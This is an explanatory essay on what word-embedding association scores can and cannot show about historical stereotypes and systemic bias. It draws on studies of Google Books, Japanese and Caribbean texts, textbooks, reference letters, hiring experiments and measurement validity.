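Charlesworth, Caliskan and Banaji (2022), in *Historical representations of social groups across 200 years of word embeddings*, studied 14 groups defined by gender, race or nationality, age, body weight and class. They used embeddings for each of 20 decades, starting in 1800, trained on about 850 billion words of English from Google Books. For each decade, they calculated how close each of about 600 traits was to the labels for a group, then subtracted its closeness to the labels for a comparison group. For Black people, for example, the comparison group was White people. They also used present-day ratings of how positive each trait is.

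On average, only 34% of a group's top ten traits were still in its top ten a decade later. For Black people, the top traits included "lonely", "helpless" and "rebellious" in 1800, and "untidy", "unruly" and "listless" in 1950. Yet for nine of the 14 groups, the average positivity of the top traits showed no significant trend over two centuries. Positivity fell for fat people, Native Americans, Asians and the young, and rose only for the poor. Charlesworth and colleagues conclude that the content of stereotypes changes while their tone mostly persists.

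The turnover may be partly noise. If two decades' scores for 400 traits differed only by random error and correlated at 0.8, only about four of the top ten traits in one decade would make the top ten in the next. A group's associations with the full list of traits were more stable, and those in 1800 correlated with those in 1990 at 0.52 on average.

The stable tone is more surprising, because surveys show a large change. In 1933, 75% of the Princeton students called Black Americans "lazy", compared with 11% in 2000–2007. Charlesworth and colleagues suggest that students became reluctant to admit negative stereotypes, which text can still reveal. But they also point out that books lag behind opinion. Manuscripts take time to reach print, publishers reissue old works, and a book from 1980 may describe how people saw women in 1800. Their method could therefore underestimate how much attitudes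 changed. Neither the surveys nor the books show whether the students were hiding their views or the books were out of date.

Charlesworth and colleagues caution that the books' writers used English, lived in Western countries and probably came from a select class, so the results describe the stereotypes that dominated written culture and not those of every part of society. In the paper's opening summary, they ask the much broader question of how past societies represented the groups in their world.

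### What Google Books contains

Google Books is a skewed record even of written culture. Pechenick, Danforth and Dodds (2015) showed in *Characterizing the Google Books corpus* that it resembles a library with one copy of each book. A novel that a million people read counts no more than an equally long novel that hardly anyone read. The name of one prolific novelist's hero appears more often in the corpus than Hitler's.

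The mix of books also changed during the twentieth century, as scientific and medical texts made up a growing part of the collection. Phrases typical of academic articles, such as the years in citations, became much more common as a result. Pechenick and colleagues therefore ask how much of any apparent shift in gendered language comes from new conventions in scientific writing. They found that only the second version of the English fiction collection largely avoids this problem.

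Charlesworth and colleagues used the collection of all English books, and some of their later results look medical. In 1850, the top traits for fat people included "jolly" and "merry". In 1950 and 1990, the top traits included "patient", which Charlesworth and colleagues think probably refers to patients with obesity. The 1990 lists also have "depressed" for fat people, "antisocial" for the young and "compulsive" for women. A collection with more books by doctors and psychiatrists would produce similar lists, though attitudes towards fat people may well have hardened too.

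To deal with this, Charlesworth and colleagues repeated their analyses on the Corpus of Historical American English, which is much smaller but keeps a balance of genres. Most of the results were similar, which is good evidence that medical books do not explain them all. The smaller corpus gave less support to the general trend in Google Books for most pairs of contrasting groups to share more of their associations over time. In Google Books, for example, the correlation between men's and women's traits rose from 0.74 in 1800 to 0.94 in 1990.

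Other claims based on Google Books have met the same objection. In *Uncontrolled corpus composition drives an apparent surge in cognitive distortions*, Schmidt, Piantadosi and Mahowald (2021) argued that changes in the mix of books explained a reported rise in language typical of depressed thinking. The researchers who had reported the rise replied that the growing share of fiction was unlikely to explain it.

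### A falling score when no writer changes

A change in who writes can have the same effect as a change in genre. For example, a hypothetical corpus might have 100 books from 1900 and 100 from 1990.

- Each book by a man has 100 windows around "she", 20 of which contain a word for home or family, and 300 around "he", 15 of which do. The rates are 20% and 5%, a ratio of 4, so the score (the base-2 logarithm of the ratio) is 2.
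- Each book by a woman has 200 windows around "she", 20 of which contain a home word, and 200 around "he", 10 of which do. The rates are 10% and 5%, a ratio of 2, so the score is 1.

Men write in exactly the same way in both years, and so do women. Only their shares of the books differ.

| | 1900 | 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Books by men | 90 | 50 |
| Books by women | 10 | 50 |
| Windows around "she" | 11,000 | 15,000 |
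| Share of these with a home word | 18.2% | 13.3% |
| Share of "he" windows with a home word | 5% | 5% |
| Ratio | 3.64 | 2.67 |
| Score | 1.86 | 1.42 |

The score falls by about a quarter because women now write half the books in this invented society. Writers have not become less inclined to link women with the home, though the lower score could be misread that way. A reader could also miss a real change in attitudes, since the score could stay flat if every writer's stereotype weakened while women's share of the books fell.

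A researcher who knows each author's sex can correct for this by counting men's and women's books separately and combining the results in the same proportions every year. Demographers use a similar method to compare death rates in populations with different age distributions. If both years are weighted as 90 books by men and 10 by women, the score for 1990 is again 1.86. The correction covers only the traits the researcher has recorded, so a shift in the authors' class or region could still change the score.

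### Japan before and after the war

In Japan, the scores and the share of women among authors did move together. Sakai, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Gendered Cultural Discourse in Japan across the Prewar–Postwar Transition*, trained an embedding for each year from 1900 to 1998 on books and magazines from the National Diet Library. They measured how much closer words for home, work and politics were to female words than to male ones. The table shows their yearly trends multiplied by the length of each period. Positive numbers mean a shift towards female words, and asterisks mark statistically significant trends.

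| Words for | 1900–1944 | 1946–1998 |
|---|---|---|
| Home | −0.004 | +0.003 |
| Work | −0.007* | +0.008* |
| Politics | −0.012* | +0.012* |

Words for work and politics became more associated with men before the war and shifted back towards women after it, though both remained mostly associated with men. Sakai and colleagues note that the turning point coincides with reforms under the American-led occupation, when women gained the vote and a new constitution guaranteed equality. They don't claim that the reforms caused the shift, which could also come from women's growing part in work and politics or from a wider change in public discourse. They accept that embeddings cannot separate these explanations.

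They also conclude that home changed less than politics and work. The evidence is good for politics, but the difference between home and work is less certain, because both followed the same down-and-up pattern and the gap between their changes in trend would fall just short of statistical significance if the estimates were independent.

Sakai and colleagues used a language model to infer the sex of 1,000 book authors a year from their names. Men were about 92% of authors in 1944 and 66% in 1998. Women's share fell gradually before the war and rose later, much like the scores for work and politics. From the late 1930s, the government suppressed many women's organisations or absorbed them into the war effort. A 1938 law let it block publications while nationalist and military material expanded. More books about imperial decrees and members of parliament would strengthen the association between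 political words and men, even if no writer's views about women had changed. Sakai and colleagues raise this possibility themselves.

The paper argues that a change in genres is unlikely to explain the trend, because the ranking of ten broad genres was almost the same from one year to the next (an average correlation of 0.97). That does not rule out a slow drift in genres over decades, or an increase in books on military subjects within a genre such as history.

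The census provides little evidence on whether the trend in the scores reflects a change in society. Across 18 occupations and all available years, the scores correlated at 0.364 with women's share of the workers. This correlation reflects both differences between occupations, such as lawyer and geisha, and changes over time, and no occupation had a significant correlation on its own. The census has no figures by sex for these occupations before 1940, so there is almost no outside data to check the prewar decline against.

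### Newspapers in the colonial Caribbean

Far fewer people could publish in the colonial Caribbean. In *Measuring Intersectional Biases in Historical Documents*, Borenstein, Stańczak and colleagues (2023) analysed about 13,000 newspaper issues, nearly all published between 1770 and 1876. They say that European colonisers wrote most of the material. Much of it is advertisements, which only a small number of wealthy white men could afford. Borenstein and colleagues therefore say that their study is skewed towards the language and perceptions of privileged people.

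The papers rarely identify anyone as non-white, although most people in these colonies were of African descent. A program found references to 601,468 people and classed 8,525 of them (1.4%) as non-white, including 1,548 women. It counted everyone else as white, so the white group must include some people whose race the papers did not mention.

Using PMI, Borenstein and colleagues found familiar gender stereotypes only for white people. "Beautiful" and "pretty" were associated with white women, and "brave" and "ingenious" with white men. They conclude that researchers must study race and gender together, because an average over all women would mostly describe white women.

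The adjectives for non-white women were more positive than those for any other group. Borenstein and colleagues suspect that this comes from advertisements to sell these women or hire out their labour, in which an agreeable character raised the price. If so, the score reflects what sellers wanted buyers to believe. Reading it as a sign of affection or respect would badly misrepresent the society and perhaps the sellers' own opinions.

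The trends are harder to interpret. The link between Caribbean countries and manual labour was strongest in the earlier periods, which Borenstein and colleagues relate to white migrants who arrived from 1750 onwards. But a few islands and periods supply much of the corpus, partly because of which newspapers survived and which governments paid to digitise, so a change in the mix of islands could also change the score. The word "poor" became more closely associated with women and non-white people, possibly because writers came to use it more to express pity than to describe poverty.

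People can find a historical explanation for almost any rise or fall in a word's popularity. The literary scholar Ted Underwood made this complaint about Google Books in Slate's *Research suggests Google Books isn't as helpful as some believed* (2015), saying that "you can come up with any story you want."

### What would make a trend credible

A trend is more convincing if the same people or outlets produced the text throughout. A newspaper can publish for a century, but few authors write for that long. *Quantification of Gender Bias and Sentiment Toward Political Leaders Over 20 Years* uses articles from one Kenyan paper, the *Daily Nation*, from 1998 to 2019 and leaves out those from international news agencies. This prevents a change in the mix of outlets from looking like a change in Kenya, although the paper's staff and readers may still have changed.

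A trend within a single newspaper may reflect changes in attitudes, events or both. Garg and colleagues found that Islam became more closely associated with terrorism in *The New York Times* after the 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center and again after September 11, 2001. A change in the mix of newspapers cannot explain this, but accurate reports of the attacks could, whatever the journalists thought of Muslims.

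The trend should also appear in several genres. Underwood told Slate that claims about cultural change need more than one corpus. Charlesworth and her co-authors later extended their work to 115 years of text from Google Books, *The New York Times* and a web crawl, according to Kellogg Insight's *How have social stereotypes changed over the last century*. Using several sources helps most when each covers the whole period and researchers report the results for each separately. If books supply the early decades and websites the later ones, the change of source can create a trend. Agreement between genres is also weaker evidence if the same class of people wrote all of them.

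Finally, researchers should compare changes in the scores with changes in an independent series, such as a census or a repeated survey. For jobs, they could test whether the occupations that women entered fastest between 1950 and 1990 were also those whose scores moved furthest towards women. Two series that both rise for 40 years will correlate even if they are unrelated, but a shared upward trend would not predict which occupations should move most. Researchers should also compare changes in the scores with changes in the share of women among authors.

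## What can an association score show about systemic bias?

Even if a trend in the scores matched the census decade by decade, it would show only that more women had become engineers, not whether universities and employers had been keeping women out. Whether they had is a question about systemic bias, which concerns both an outcome and how institutions produce it.

### What counts as systemic bias

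Many definitions of systemic bias come from research on race. In *Systemic racism*, Banaji, Fiske and Massey (2021) define the term as racial inequality of opportunity and outcome that is built into the workings of a society. They find it in institutions, laws and government programmes, individual minds and everyday interactions, and they hold that it can operate without anyone intending harm or noticing it. *What Structural Racism Is (or Is Not) and How to Measure It* cites Gil Gee and Chandra Ford's definition, which places structural racism in large-scale systems, institutions and ideologies, whose mechanisms "do not require the actions or intent of individuals".

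If systemic bias is defined to include what individual people believe, a score that reveals a widespread stereotype is evidence about one part of it. If the definition covers only the disadvantage that institutions, rules and shared practices produce, the stereotype is at most a clue.

Economists have made the narrower idea measurable. Bohren, Hull and Imas (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination*, start with total discrimination, the gap in treatment between equally qualified members of two groups. Part of the gap may be direct, where a decision-maker treats two people who otherwise look the same differently because of their group. The rest is systemic, and arises because decisions made elsewhere, often earlier, have given the groups different records.

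Their example is *Griggs v. Duke Power*, a US Supreme Court case about a company that required a high-school diploma for transfers between jobs. The rule treated Black and White employees with the same education alike, so there was no direct discrimination. But the diploma had no bearing on the work, and many Black employees who could do the jobs didn't have one, partly because of discrimination in schools. The court ruled against the company.

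A word count would probably miss this kind of bias. A diploma rule need not mention race, so a score calculated from the company's rulebook could be zero. But a law against racial discrimination could score as hostile to the people it protects, because it mentions them near unpleasant words such as "unequal".

### A trace, a part or a cause

People who cite association scores as evidence of systemic bias may be making any of three claims:

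- **Text is a trace of unequal conditions.** This needs independent measures of those conditions and evidence that they influenced the scores.
- **Text is part of the system.** This needs evidence about who issues the text, who has to use it and what happens to people as a result.
- **Text is a cause of later bias.** This needs evidence that people or machines behave differently after learning from it, ideally from experiments.

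One book can fit all three descriptions. A school reading book in which every nurse is a woman may reflect the local workforce, be required in every classroom and influence what pupils expect to become.

The objection that text shows only its writers' perceptions is serious if text is treated as a trace of social conditions, because those conditions reach a corpus only through writers. The objection is much weaker against the claim that text is part of the system, since a legislator's perception of a group can matter a great deal even if nobody else shares it. It hardly affects the claim that text helps cause bias, because readers can pick up an association that the writer was quoting, mocking or reporting.

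### Stronger stereotypes in richer countries

Napp (2023), in *Gender stereotypes embedded in natural language*, found that stereotypes are, if anything, stronger in the languages of more equal countries. Text therefore does not seem to simply reflect gender inequality, since stereotypes should then be stronger in the languages of less equal countries.

Napp used embeddings trained on 82 language editions of Wikipedia and 75 language collections from Common Crawl. For each language, Napp ran WEATs measuring how strongly the text associated men with careers, maths and science, and women with family and the arts, but left out the final division by the standard deviation. Napp paired each corpus with the country whose residents contribute most to that language's Wikipedia. Across 63 countries, the combined score correlated at 0.67 with an index of the country's individualism and at 0.54 with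 national income. When Napp used both to predict the scores, only individualism remained significant.

For careers and family, the web text paired with the United States scored 0.042 and the text paired with Bangladesh scored −0.003. If the scores measured gender inequality, Bangladesh would have less of it in this respect than the United States.

Countries that were one standard deviation more equal on an index of women's position in education, work, politics and health also had scores about 0.3 standard deviations more stereotyped. This relationship mostly disappeared when Napp controlled for income or individualism, so the study does not show that equality itself strengthens stereotypes. But women's participation in the labour force had no reliable relationship with the scores, although one might expect scores on a test about careers and families to vary with it.

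One explanation is that the scores reflect a particular kind of inequality. Sociologists distinguish vertical inequality, such as unequal access to schooling or jobs, from horizontal separation, in which women and men have similar access but enter different fields. Rich countries often have less vertical inequality but more horizontal separation, a pattern known as the gender-equality paradox. Caliskan and Lewis, in *Social biases in word embeddings and their relation to human cognition*, report a result that fits this explanation. In Lewis and Lupyan's study of 25 languages, the link between men and careers tended to be stronger in the languages of countries where women were a smaller share of science and engineering graduates.

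Napp also considers explanations based on how people interpret what they see. As open claims of male superiority lose support, people may put more weight on the idea that the sexes are equal but different. Or they may explain the same behaviour differently. They may see a mother who stays at home as following her own preference where women appear free to choose, but as doing her duty where custom expects it of her. Behaviour attributed to duty is weaker evidence of what women are like. Napp thinks this is perhaps the most plausible explanation, but cannot separate it from the others with the data.

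The comparison between languages may also be flawed. Napp translated word lists from American IATs, and the science list includes "Einstein" and "NASA". Grammar can distort the scores too. Caliskan and Lewis describe a Polish test that appeared to link science with women because most of the Polish science words were grammatically feminine. The usual stereotype appeared once researchers removed grammatical gender from the embedding. A test in Turkish, which has no separate words for "he" and "she", also gave a result that conflicted with Turkish speakers' IAT scores.

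Poorer countries may have less text online, and an embedding trained on too little text can push the scores for real associations towards zero. Napp's results held up with other word lists, with another translation tool, when the sample was limited to mostly rich countries, and after controls for gendered grammar and language family. So measurement problems probably don't explain the whole pattern, but they make it risky to compare any two countries by their scores.

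### School textbooks

Textbooks are a better case for treating text as part of the system, because institutions choose them and pupils have little say. For *Sexist textbooks*, Crawfurd, Saintis-Miller and Todd (2024) searched the website of every education ministry in the world, along with some other sites, for learning materials in English. They collected 1,255 books from 34 countries, containing more than 37 million words in total. Governments published almost all the books from outside Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States.

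The books contained 178,142 male nouns and pronouns and 82,113 female ones, so about 32% were female. To look for stereotypes, Crawfurd and colleagues counted occupations and gendered words in the same sentence, trained a word2vec embedding, and used a program that links adjectives and verbs to the people they refer to. In the embedding, "leader", "authority" and "powerful" leaned most towards men, and "wedding", "slim" and "cousins" leaned most towards women.

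Of the 20 occupations mentioned most often, only "nurse" and "domestic help" appeared more often with female words than with male ones. This is partly because the books mention women less. If an occupation had no link with either sex, only about 32% of the gendered words near it would be female. An occupation with 40% would count as male in this comparison, but PMI would score it as leaning female, because it would be about 1.4 times as likely to appear near a given female word as near a given male one.

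Both figures are valid, but they suit different claims. PMI is better for testing whether writers link a job with women more than they link other things with women. The raw count is more useful for measuring what pupils encounter. A child who reads about six male doctors and four female ones has still read about more men, and PMI would remove the shortage of women that Crawfurd and colleagues wanted to document.

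The books also differed by region. In South Asia, 14 of the 15 most common occupations leaned male. In the three high-income countries, 6 of the 15 leaned female or were about even. Books from low-income countries had the strongest links between women and words for home and appearance, while the link between men and work was similar at most income levels. This does not match Napp's finding that richer countries have stronger stereotypes. The two studies used different languages, countries, word lists and kinds of text, and what a ministry approves for schools may differ from what people write online.

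Crawfurd and colleagues then compared the books with outside measures of women's position, adjusting for national income and for each book's subject, grade and length. The table shows how much the share of female words changed when a country was one standard deviation higher on each measure.

| Outside measure | Change in the share of female words |
|---|---|
| Women's legal and economic rights | +5.0 points |
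| Government policy on girls' education | +4.0 points |
| Women's share of seats in parliament | +3.0 points |
| Equal enrolment in secondary school | +2.1 points |
| Marriage among teenage girls | −2.2 points |

These results concern how often the books mention women, so they do not show that association scores track women's rights. The measures also overlap so much that, when the researchers entered them together with a broader index of discrimination, only secondary enrolment remained significant. That analysis covered 20 countries and used whatever books were online. Crawfurd and colleagues add that unequal norms could produce biased books or result from them.

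### Why the writers' position matters

Even if the textbook scores show only how a few officials and authors see women, those perceptions become part of the lessons in most of these countries, because the government supplies approved books to schools. A Pakistani home economics book for grade 7, for example, discusses how pupils can help their mothers with housework. The same passage on a blog would add the same amount to a co-occurrence count, even though nobody would have to study it.

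Banaji and colleagues similarly argue that the biases of powerless people have little consequence. Their history of American housing includes texts that had force because of who issued them. In 1924, the national association of estate agents adopted a code of ethics that barred members from bringing people of any race or nationality into a neighbourhood if their presence would lower property values. Three years later, the Chicago Real Estate Board wrote a model contract in which homeowners agreed not to sell or rent to African Americans. Once most owners in an area had signed, anyone who broke the agreement could be sued. The contract expressed its writers' perception of Black people, but it also kept Black families out of houses.

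The same reasoning applies to laws, court opinions and, to a lesser extent, news. Ash and colleagues' study of judges matters here because a judge who associates women with the home also decides cases about women's rights. Newspaper editors decide which groups a large audience reads about and in what context, though they cannot compel anyone.

A text's position in a system does not alone prove that the text causes disadvantage. A stereotyped textbook that teachers don't use, for example, is barely part of a school system. Crawfurd and colleagues cite a 2011 international survey in which at least 70% of maths and science teachers relied mainly on textbooks, but they found little evidence on how biased books affect children. In one study from Bangladesh, children who received gender-sensitive stories were more likely to agree that girls and boys should do the same things when they grow up.

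### Letters, hiring and pay

Text has a more direct effect when someone uses it to choose between people. Hochleitner, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *How Tinted Are Your Glasses*, studied reference letters for economists seeking academic jobs. Women received fewer letters that stressed ability and more "grindstone" letters, the researchers' term for those that stressed hard work. Letters in some other fields show few such differences.

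A recommendation letter records one writer's view, but it can disadvantage a woman even when a university's recruiters have no prejudice. Recruiters who treat candidates with the same letter alike do not discriminate directly, but if women tend to get weaker letters than equally able men, they will still lose out. In a field experiment, Bohren and colleagues showed how gender differences in the language of letters can lead to systemic discrimination in hiring for science and technology jobs.

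An association score could reveal that the letters use different words for women and men. It could not show whether the women were equally able, or whether recruiters prefer "brilliant" to "diligent". For that, researchers need evidence about qualifications and decisions. An earlier experiment by Bohren and colleagues illustrates how much they need. Hiring managers rated three sets of otherwise similar résumés:

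1. The first set had distinctively White names and the work experience that White applicants would typically have gained.
2. The second had distinctively Black names and the same experience.
3. The third had distinctively Black names and less experience, to match the discrimination that an earlier study had measured among employers.

The third set scored about 0.2 standard deviations below the first. The difference between the first two sets, which measures direct discrimination, was small and not significant. Most of the gap therefore came from the lost experience, even though the managers knew about the earlier discrimination and how it had affected the résumés. Text written by these managers might have shown little racial stereotyping, but the applicants would still have scored lower because other employers had discriminated against them.

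A study with "systemic" in its title may not provide this kind of evidence. *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* describes a nationwide experiment in which researchers repeatedly applied for entry-level jobs at particular companies to find out which ones discriminate. In Bohren and colleagues' terms, such experiments measure direct discrimination, because the applications differ only in the applicant's apparent group. Galos and Coppock (2023) explain that the great advantage of these experiments is that they avoid the problem of different kinds of people applying for different jobs.

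Pay data can reflect a longer series of events. *Treatment effects without multicollinearity* (2024) applies the same division to earnings. It estimates total discrimination against Black workers at $3,740 a year, of which $2,230 is direct. That leaves about $1,510 of systemic discrimination, which reaches workers through differences in education and employment. The split depends on which background characteristics the data include, but it measures a loss to people, while association scores have no unit that could be converted into dollars or jobs.

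### Do people learn stereotypes from word patterns?

Caliskan and Lewis propose the causal embedding hypothesis, which holds that people may acquire stereotypes from the statistics of the language around them. A child who never hears anyone say that scientists are men might still come to think so because "scientist" keeps appearing near male words. The hypothesis requires only that people use the same information as word2vec, not that the brain works like it.

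Children could plausibly learn stereotypes from which words occur together. Eight-month-old babies can find the boundaries between words in a stream of speech by tracking which sounds go together, and children have plenty of time to learn. About 60% of American kindergartners draw a man when asked to draw a scientist, and by high school about 80% do. But children also see scientists on television and hear explicit statements about them, so the drawings do not isolate the effect of word patterns.

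Caliskan and Lewis acknowledge that nearly all the evidence is correlational. They consider it almost certain that people's biases shape language, which would produce the same correlations as language shaping people's biases. Both could happen at once. They suggest checking whether changes in language come before changes in attitudes, and running experiments that alter what people read or hear. However, a short laboratory session may not expose people to enough language to change an association built up over years.

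In *Online images amplify gender bias*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024) asked 423 Americans to search Google. One group looked for news text describing occupations and another looked for images of them, with each person given 22 occupations chosen at random from a list of 54. A control group searched for unrelated things such as apples and guitars. Everyone then rated how strongly they associated each occupation with women or men, on a scale from −1 to 1.

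People who had searched for images gave more gendered ratings than the other two groups, by 0.06 on average. The text group's ratings differed from the control group's by only 0.001. "Model" scored −0.32 after text searches and −0.62 after image searches. On an implicit association test, the image group showed stronger associations than the control group, both immediately and three days later, but did not differ significantly from the text group (p = 0.09).

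The experiment is good evidence that seeing images online can strengthen people's stated stereotypes, but it provides no evidence that reading text does. One reason may be that a sentence such as "The doctor administered the test" does not mention the doctor's sex, while a photograph usually shows it. The descriptions that the text group found were much less gendered.

Text may still have a small effect that the experiment didn't detect, and small effects might accumulate over years of schooling. Everyone in the control group had already been reading all their lives, and the text group read only 22 more descriptions. The researchers' equivalence test could rule out only differences of 0.11 or more, nearly twice the effect they found for images.

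### Machines that learn from text

The causal claim is easier to establish for language models because developers can change the text they train them on. Training adjusts a model's parameters to fit the patterns in that text, regardless of what produced those patterns.

Caliskan and Lewis give the example of translation from a language with one word for both "he" and "she". Systems that relied on embeddings tended to translate a sentence about a nurse as "She is a nurse". The user gets "she" whether the association came from employment figures, prejudice or habit.

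The corpus score alone still cannot predict how a particular system will treat people. Post-training changed how often OLMo 3 wrote about women, in the opposite direction from that expected from its training text. Someone who suspects a hiring program is unfair therefore has to test its decisions on comparable applicants. If many employers use a biased program to screen applicants, an association that began in text can become an institutional practice.

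### Which groups did the researchers test?

Any claim that a corpus is biased against a group also depends on which other groups researchers included. *Wide range screening of algorithmic bias in word embedding models* (Rozado, 2020) reviewed 28 papers on bias in embeddings. Of these, 26 discussed gender and 15 race or ethnicity, but very few covered age or religion. None considered that a gender bias might disadvantage men.

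Rozado tested many more groups in seven widely used embedding models. For each comparison, he drew a line between two sets of words, such as those for men and women, and measured where 3,623 positive and negative words fell along it. Words for women were generally closer to positive words than words for men were, as Charlesworth and colleagues found in their good–bad test. In most models, names popular among African Americans were more closely associated with negative words, as were words for conservatives, Muslims, old people, boys, people of plain appearance, and the working and middle classes, each compared with a contrasting group.

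The choice of words also affected the result. The WEAT's list of 50 pleasant and unpleasant words showed no overall difference between men and women, but most of the 16 other lists Rozado tried showed a bias in favour of women. "Programmer" and "engineer" are closer to words for men in most models, but so are "janitor", "beggar" and "murderer". A researcher could therefore find a bias against women by testing only prestigious jobs, or against men by testing only words for crime and poverty.

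People can describe a group warmly and still portray it as having little power. In the textbooks, Crawfurd and colleagues found that words used for female characters were slightly more positive than those for male characters (by 0.07 standard deviations) but also less dominant (by 0.08). Rozado's conclusion that concern about bias against women in embeddings is perhaps overstated therefore goes too far. Sorting words into positive and negative also groups different attitudes together. As Rozado points out, "sufferer" and "uncompassionate" both count as negative, although the first invites sympathy and the second blame.

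His results more strongly undermine the practice of treating a negative association as proof of systemic bias. Anyone who accepts that proof for one group would also have to accept it for conservatives, boys and people of plain appearance. Institutions may well treat some of these groups unfairly, but we can only find out by studying how institutions treat them. The table shows how the same standard applies to other claims.

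| Claim | Can an association score support it? | Other evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| In this corpus, "nurse" appears at a higher rate near "she" than near "he" | Yes, on its own | Only a margin of error |
| These textbooks link leadership with men more than with women | Yes, on its own | A check that other sensible word lists give the same result |
| Unequal conditions helped to produce the association | Only with other evidence | Census, school or pay data, and grounds for ruling out other causes |
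| Gendered reference letters cost women jobs | Only with other evidence | Hiring experiments with equally qualified applicants |
| Stereotyped job descriptions contribute to a pay gap | Only with other evidence | Pay data for equally qualified workers, and evidence that the descriptions affect who applies or gets hired |
| Reading these texts strengthens people's stereotypes | Only with other evidence | Experiments that change what people read |
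| A hiring program trained on this corpus is unfair | Only with other evidence | Tests of the program's own decisions |
| A country with a lower score treats women more equally | No | Direct measures of law, schooling, work and pay |
| An institution whose documents score zero has no systemic bias | No | Data on how its rules affect each group |
| One group suffers more systemic bias than another because its words are more negative | No | Comparable data on how institutions treat both groups |

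## How can a study tell the explanations apart?

Hiring experiments and pay data show what happens to people, but not what an association score measures. A score could reflect facts about society, the writers' own beliefs, an association that writers repeat because it is common in their culture, or habits of writing. Psychologists have a similar problem when they measure something they can't observe directly, such as anxiety. They assess a test's construct validity, the degree to which it measures what its users say it measures.

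### Agreement, independence and prediction

According to *Evaluating the Construct Validity of Text Embeddings with Application to Survey Questions* (2022), a measure should correlate highly with other measures of the same or a similar thing (convergent validity) and poorly with measures of different things (discriminant validity). For example, scores on an anxiety questionnaire should correlate highly with clinicians' ratings of anxiety and only weakly with reading speed. A third check is whether the questionnaire predicts outcomes that anxiety should affect, such as who avoids speaking in public.

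WEAT scores can agree with IAT results without measuring prejudice. In van Loon and colleagues' study of tweets, the two agreed, but probably only because of how often the names appeared. A researcher who had checked only for agreement would have concluded that the scores measured prejudice.

The outcomes a score should predict depend on what it is claimed to measure. *Guilty by association* (2021) analysed more than 3 million Dutch news items and concluded that newspapers' portrayals of minorities had moved further and further from the facts about their integration. If so, a score that accurately measured those portrayals would match the integration figures poorly. *Associations Measured = Stereotypes Conveyed?* therefore argues that matching outside facts can't validate a claim about what a text conveys, and that the right standard is how people understand the text. A poor match would be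 a serious problem only if the score were used to measure integration.

### Biased compared with what?

Bommasani and Liang (2022), in *Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement*, applied checks like these to measures of bias in text and embeddings. They define social bias as the distance between the associations in a text and a reference that the researcher must state. For text, they count the passages that link a job with each group, convert the counts into shares, and add up the differences from the reference shares.

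In the invented corpus, 250 windows pair "nurse" with "she" and 90 pair it with "he". If no window contains both pronouns, the shares are 74% and 26%. Compared with an equal split, the bias is 0.47, towards women. If women are 90% of nurses and the workforce is the reference, the bias is 0.33, towards men. Two critics could therefore correctly calculate opposite biases from the same counts by choosing different references.

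Bommasani and Liang tested their measures against eight criteria, including whether a measure's formula fits the definition of bias. One earlier measure failed that test because, with two groups, it in effect adds the cosine between "scientist" and "man" to the cosine between "scientist" and "woman", when it should subtract one from the other.

Across eight jobs, the automatic counts for text had a rank correlation of 0.90 with counts by people who read the passages and decided which gender each one linked with the job. For embeddings, the new measure's rank correlation with women's share of 104 occupations in 2010 was 0.42, lower than the 0.51 for Caliskan and colleagues' method and the 0.63 for Garg and colleagues'. The new measure did better than both at tracking averages over the twentieth century (0.83), but that comparison has only about ten data points.

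Testing whether a measure predicts employment figures also can't separate facts from stereotypes. None of the eight criteria requires a measure to be unaffected by unrelated things, a check that the WEAT failed in the study of tweets.

### What embeddings mix together

In *The Proxy Presumption*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) warn against treating a convenient quantity, usually cosine similarity, as a measure of a social concept without checking that it is one. They argue that an embedding mixes the concept with the text's topic, style and authorship, so their main test is whether the measure is independent of these. Plisiecki (2026) adds in *The Prediction-Measurement Gap* that developers design most embeddings for prediction and search, and that what works well for those purposes may be a poor scientific instrument.

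Suppose an article's vector has two separate parts, one for its attitude to immigrants, with a length of 1, and one for its topic, with a length of 3. Two articles on border policy with opposite attitudes have a cosine of (−1 + 9) / 10, or 0.8, while two articles on unrelated topics with the same attitude have a cosine of (1 + 0) / 10, or 0.1. A study that used the cosine to measure shared attitudes would therefore rank the two pairs in the wrong order.

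Real embeddings do not even keep the parts separate. Li and colleagues offer a proof that training on text alone can't guarantee this. Let c be the strength of the attitude in an article and z its formality, and assume that the two are independent and follow bell curves with the same spread. Now define two new quantities:

u = (c + z) / √2 and v = (z − c) / √2

The variables u and v are also independent and follow the same bell curves as c and z. A model that uses u and v therefore fits the whole corpus exactly as well as one that uses c and z, so the text gives no reason to prefer either. If the program scores articles by u, a neutral article with a formality of 1.4 gets the same score, about 1, as an article of average formality with an attitude of 1.4.

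The proof depends on how attitude and formality are distributed. If their distributions were skewed, this kind of mixing would usually be detectable, although more complicated kinds might not be. The proof also covers only training without labels or other outside information, and a researcher who runs a WEAT supplies outside information in the form of word lists. So the proof does not show that every WEAT score is a mixture, though the study of tweets is evidence that some are.

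The proof also doesn't show that a validated score is impossible. In the example, c equals (u − v) / √2, so the embedding still contains all the information about the attitude. If people rated the attitude of a few hundred articles, an ordinary regression could recover that formula. Li and colleagues say they aim to make such measures testable, not to prohibit them.

### A protocol for testing a score

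Their protocol has three phases:

1. Define the concept and list what might be confused with it. Collect texts that clearly express it, texts that clearly don't and borderline cases, then ask experts whether the scores rank them sensibly and which words seem to be responsible.
2. Design the measure to reduce the influence of everything else, for example by replacing people's names with placeholders or removing the parts of an embedding that predict topic.
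3. Report the results on "Validity Cards". At a minimum, these cover whether the score is stable under small changes of method, and whether it adds information beyond topic and style. Where possible, they also cover agreement with an independent measure and prediction of outcomes, including one outcome that the concept should *not* predict.

For the second phase, Li and colleagues also propose subtracting the score of a neutralised version of the same text. A language model rewrites an article to remove the attitude but keep the topic, and the researcher calculates

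adjusted score = score of the original − score of the neutral version

If the original scores 0.42 and the neutral version scores 0.25, the adjusted score is 0.17. The 0.25 is supposed to be the part of the original score that comes from topic and style.

This works only if the rewrite changes nothing else. A language model has its own style and associations, so its "neutral" article may not be neutral. The subtraction also removes any bias in the choice of topic. If an editor covers immigrants only when they are in court, the neutral version is also about immigrants in court, so subtracting its score removes the effect of the editor's choice. Li and colleagues do not test the method on data.

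Li and colleagues try two of the checks on a score for gratitude in online comments. The score was stable across eight variants of the method, with an agreement of 0.85, where 1 is perfect. But the comments' topics accounted for 78% of the variation in the score, which they treat as a warning sign. Topic and style alone gave a 96.6% chance of ranking a grateful comment above another comment, and adding the score raised that to 98.3%.

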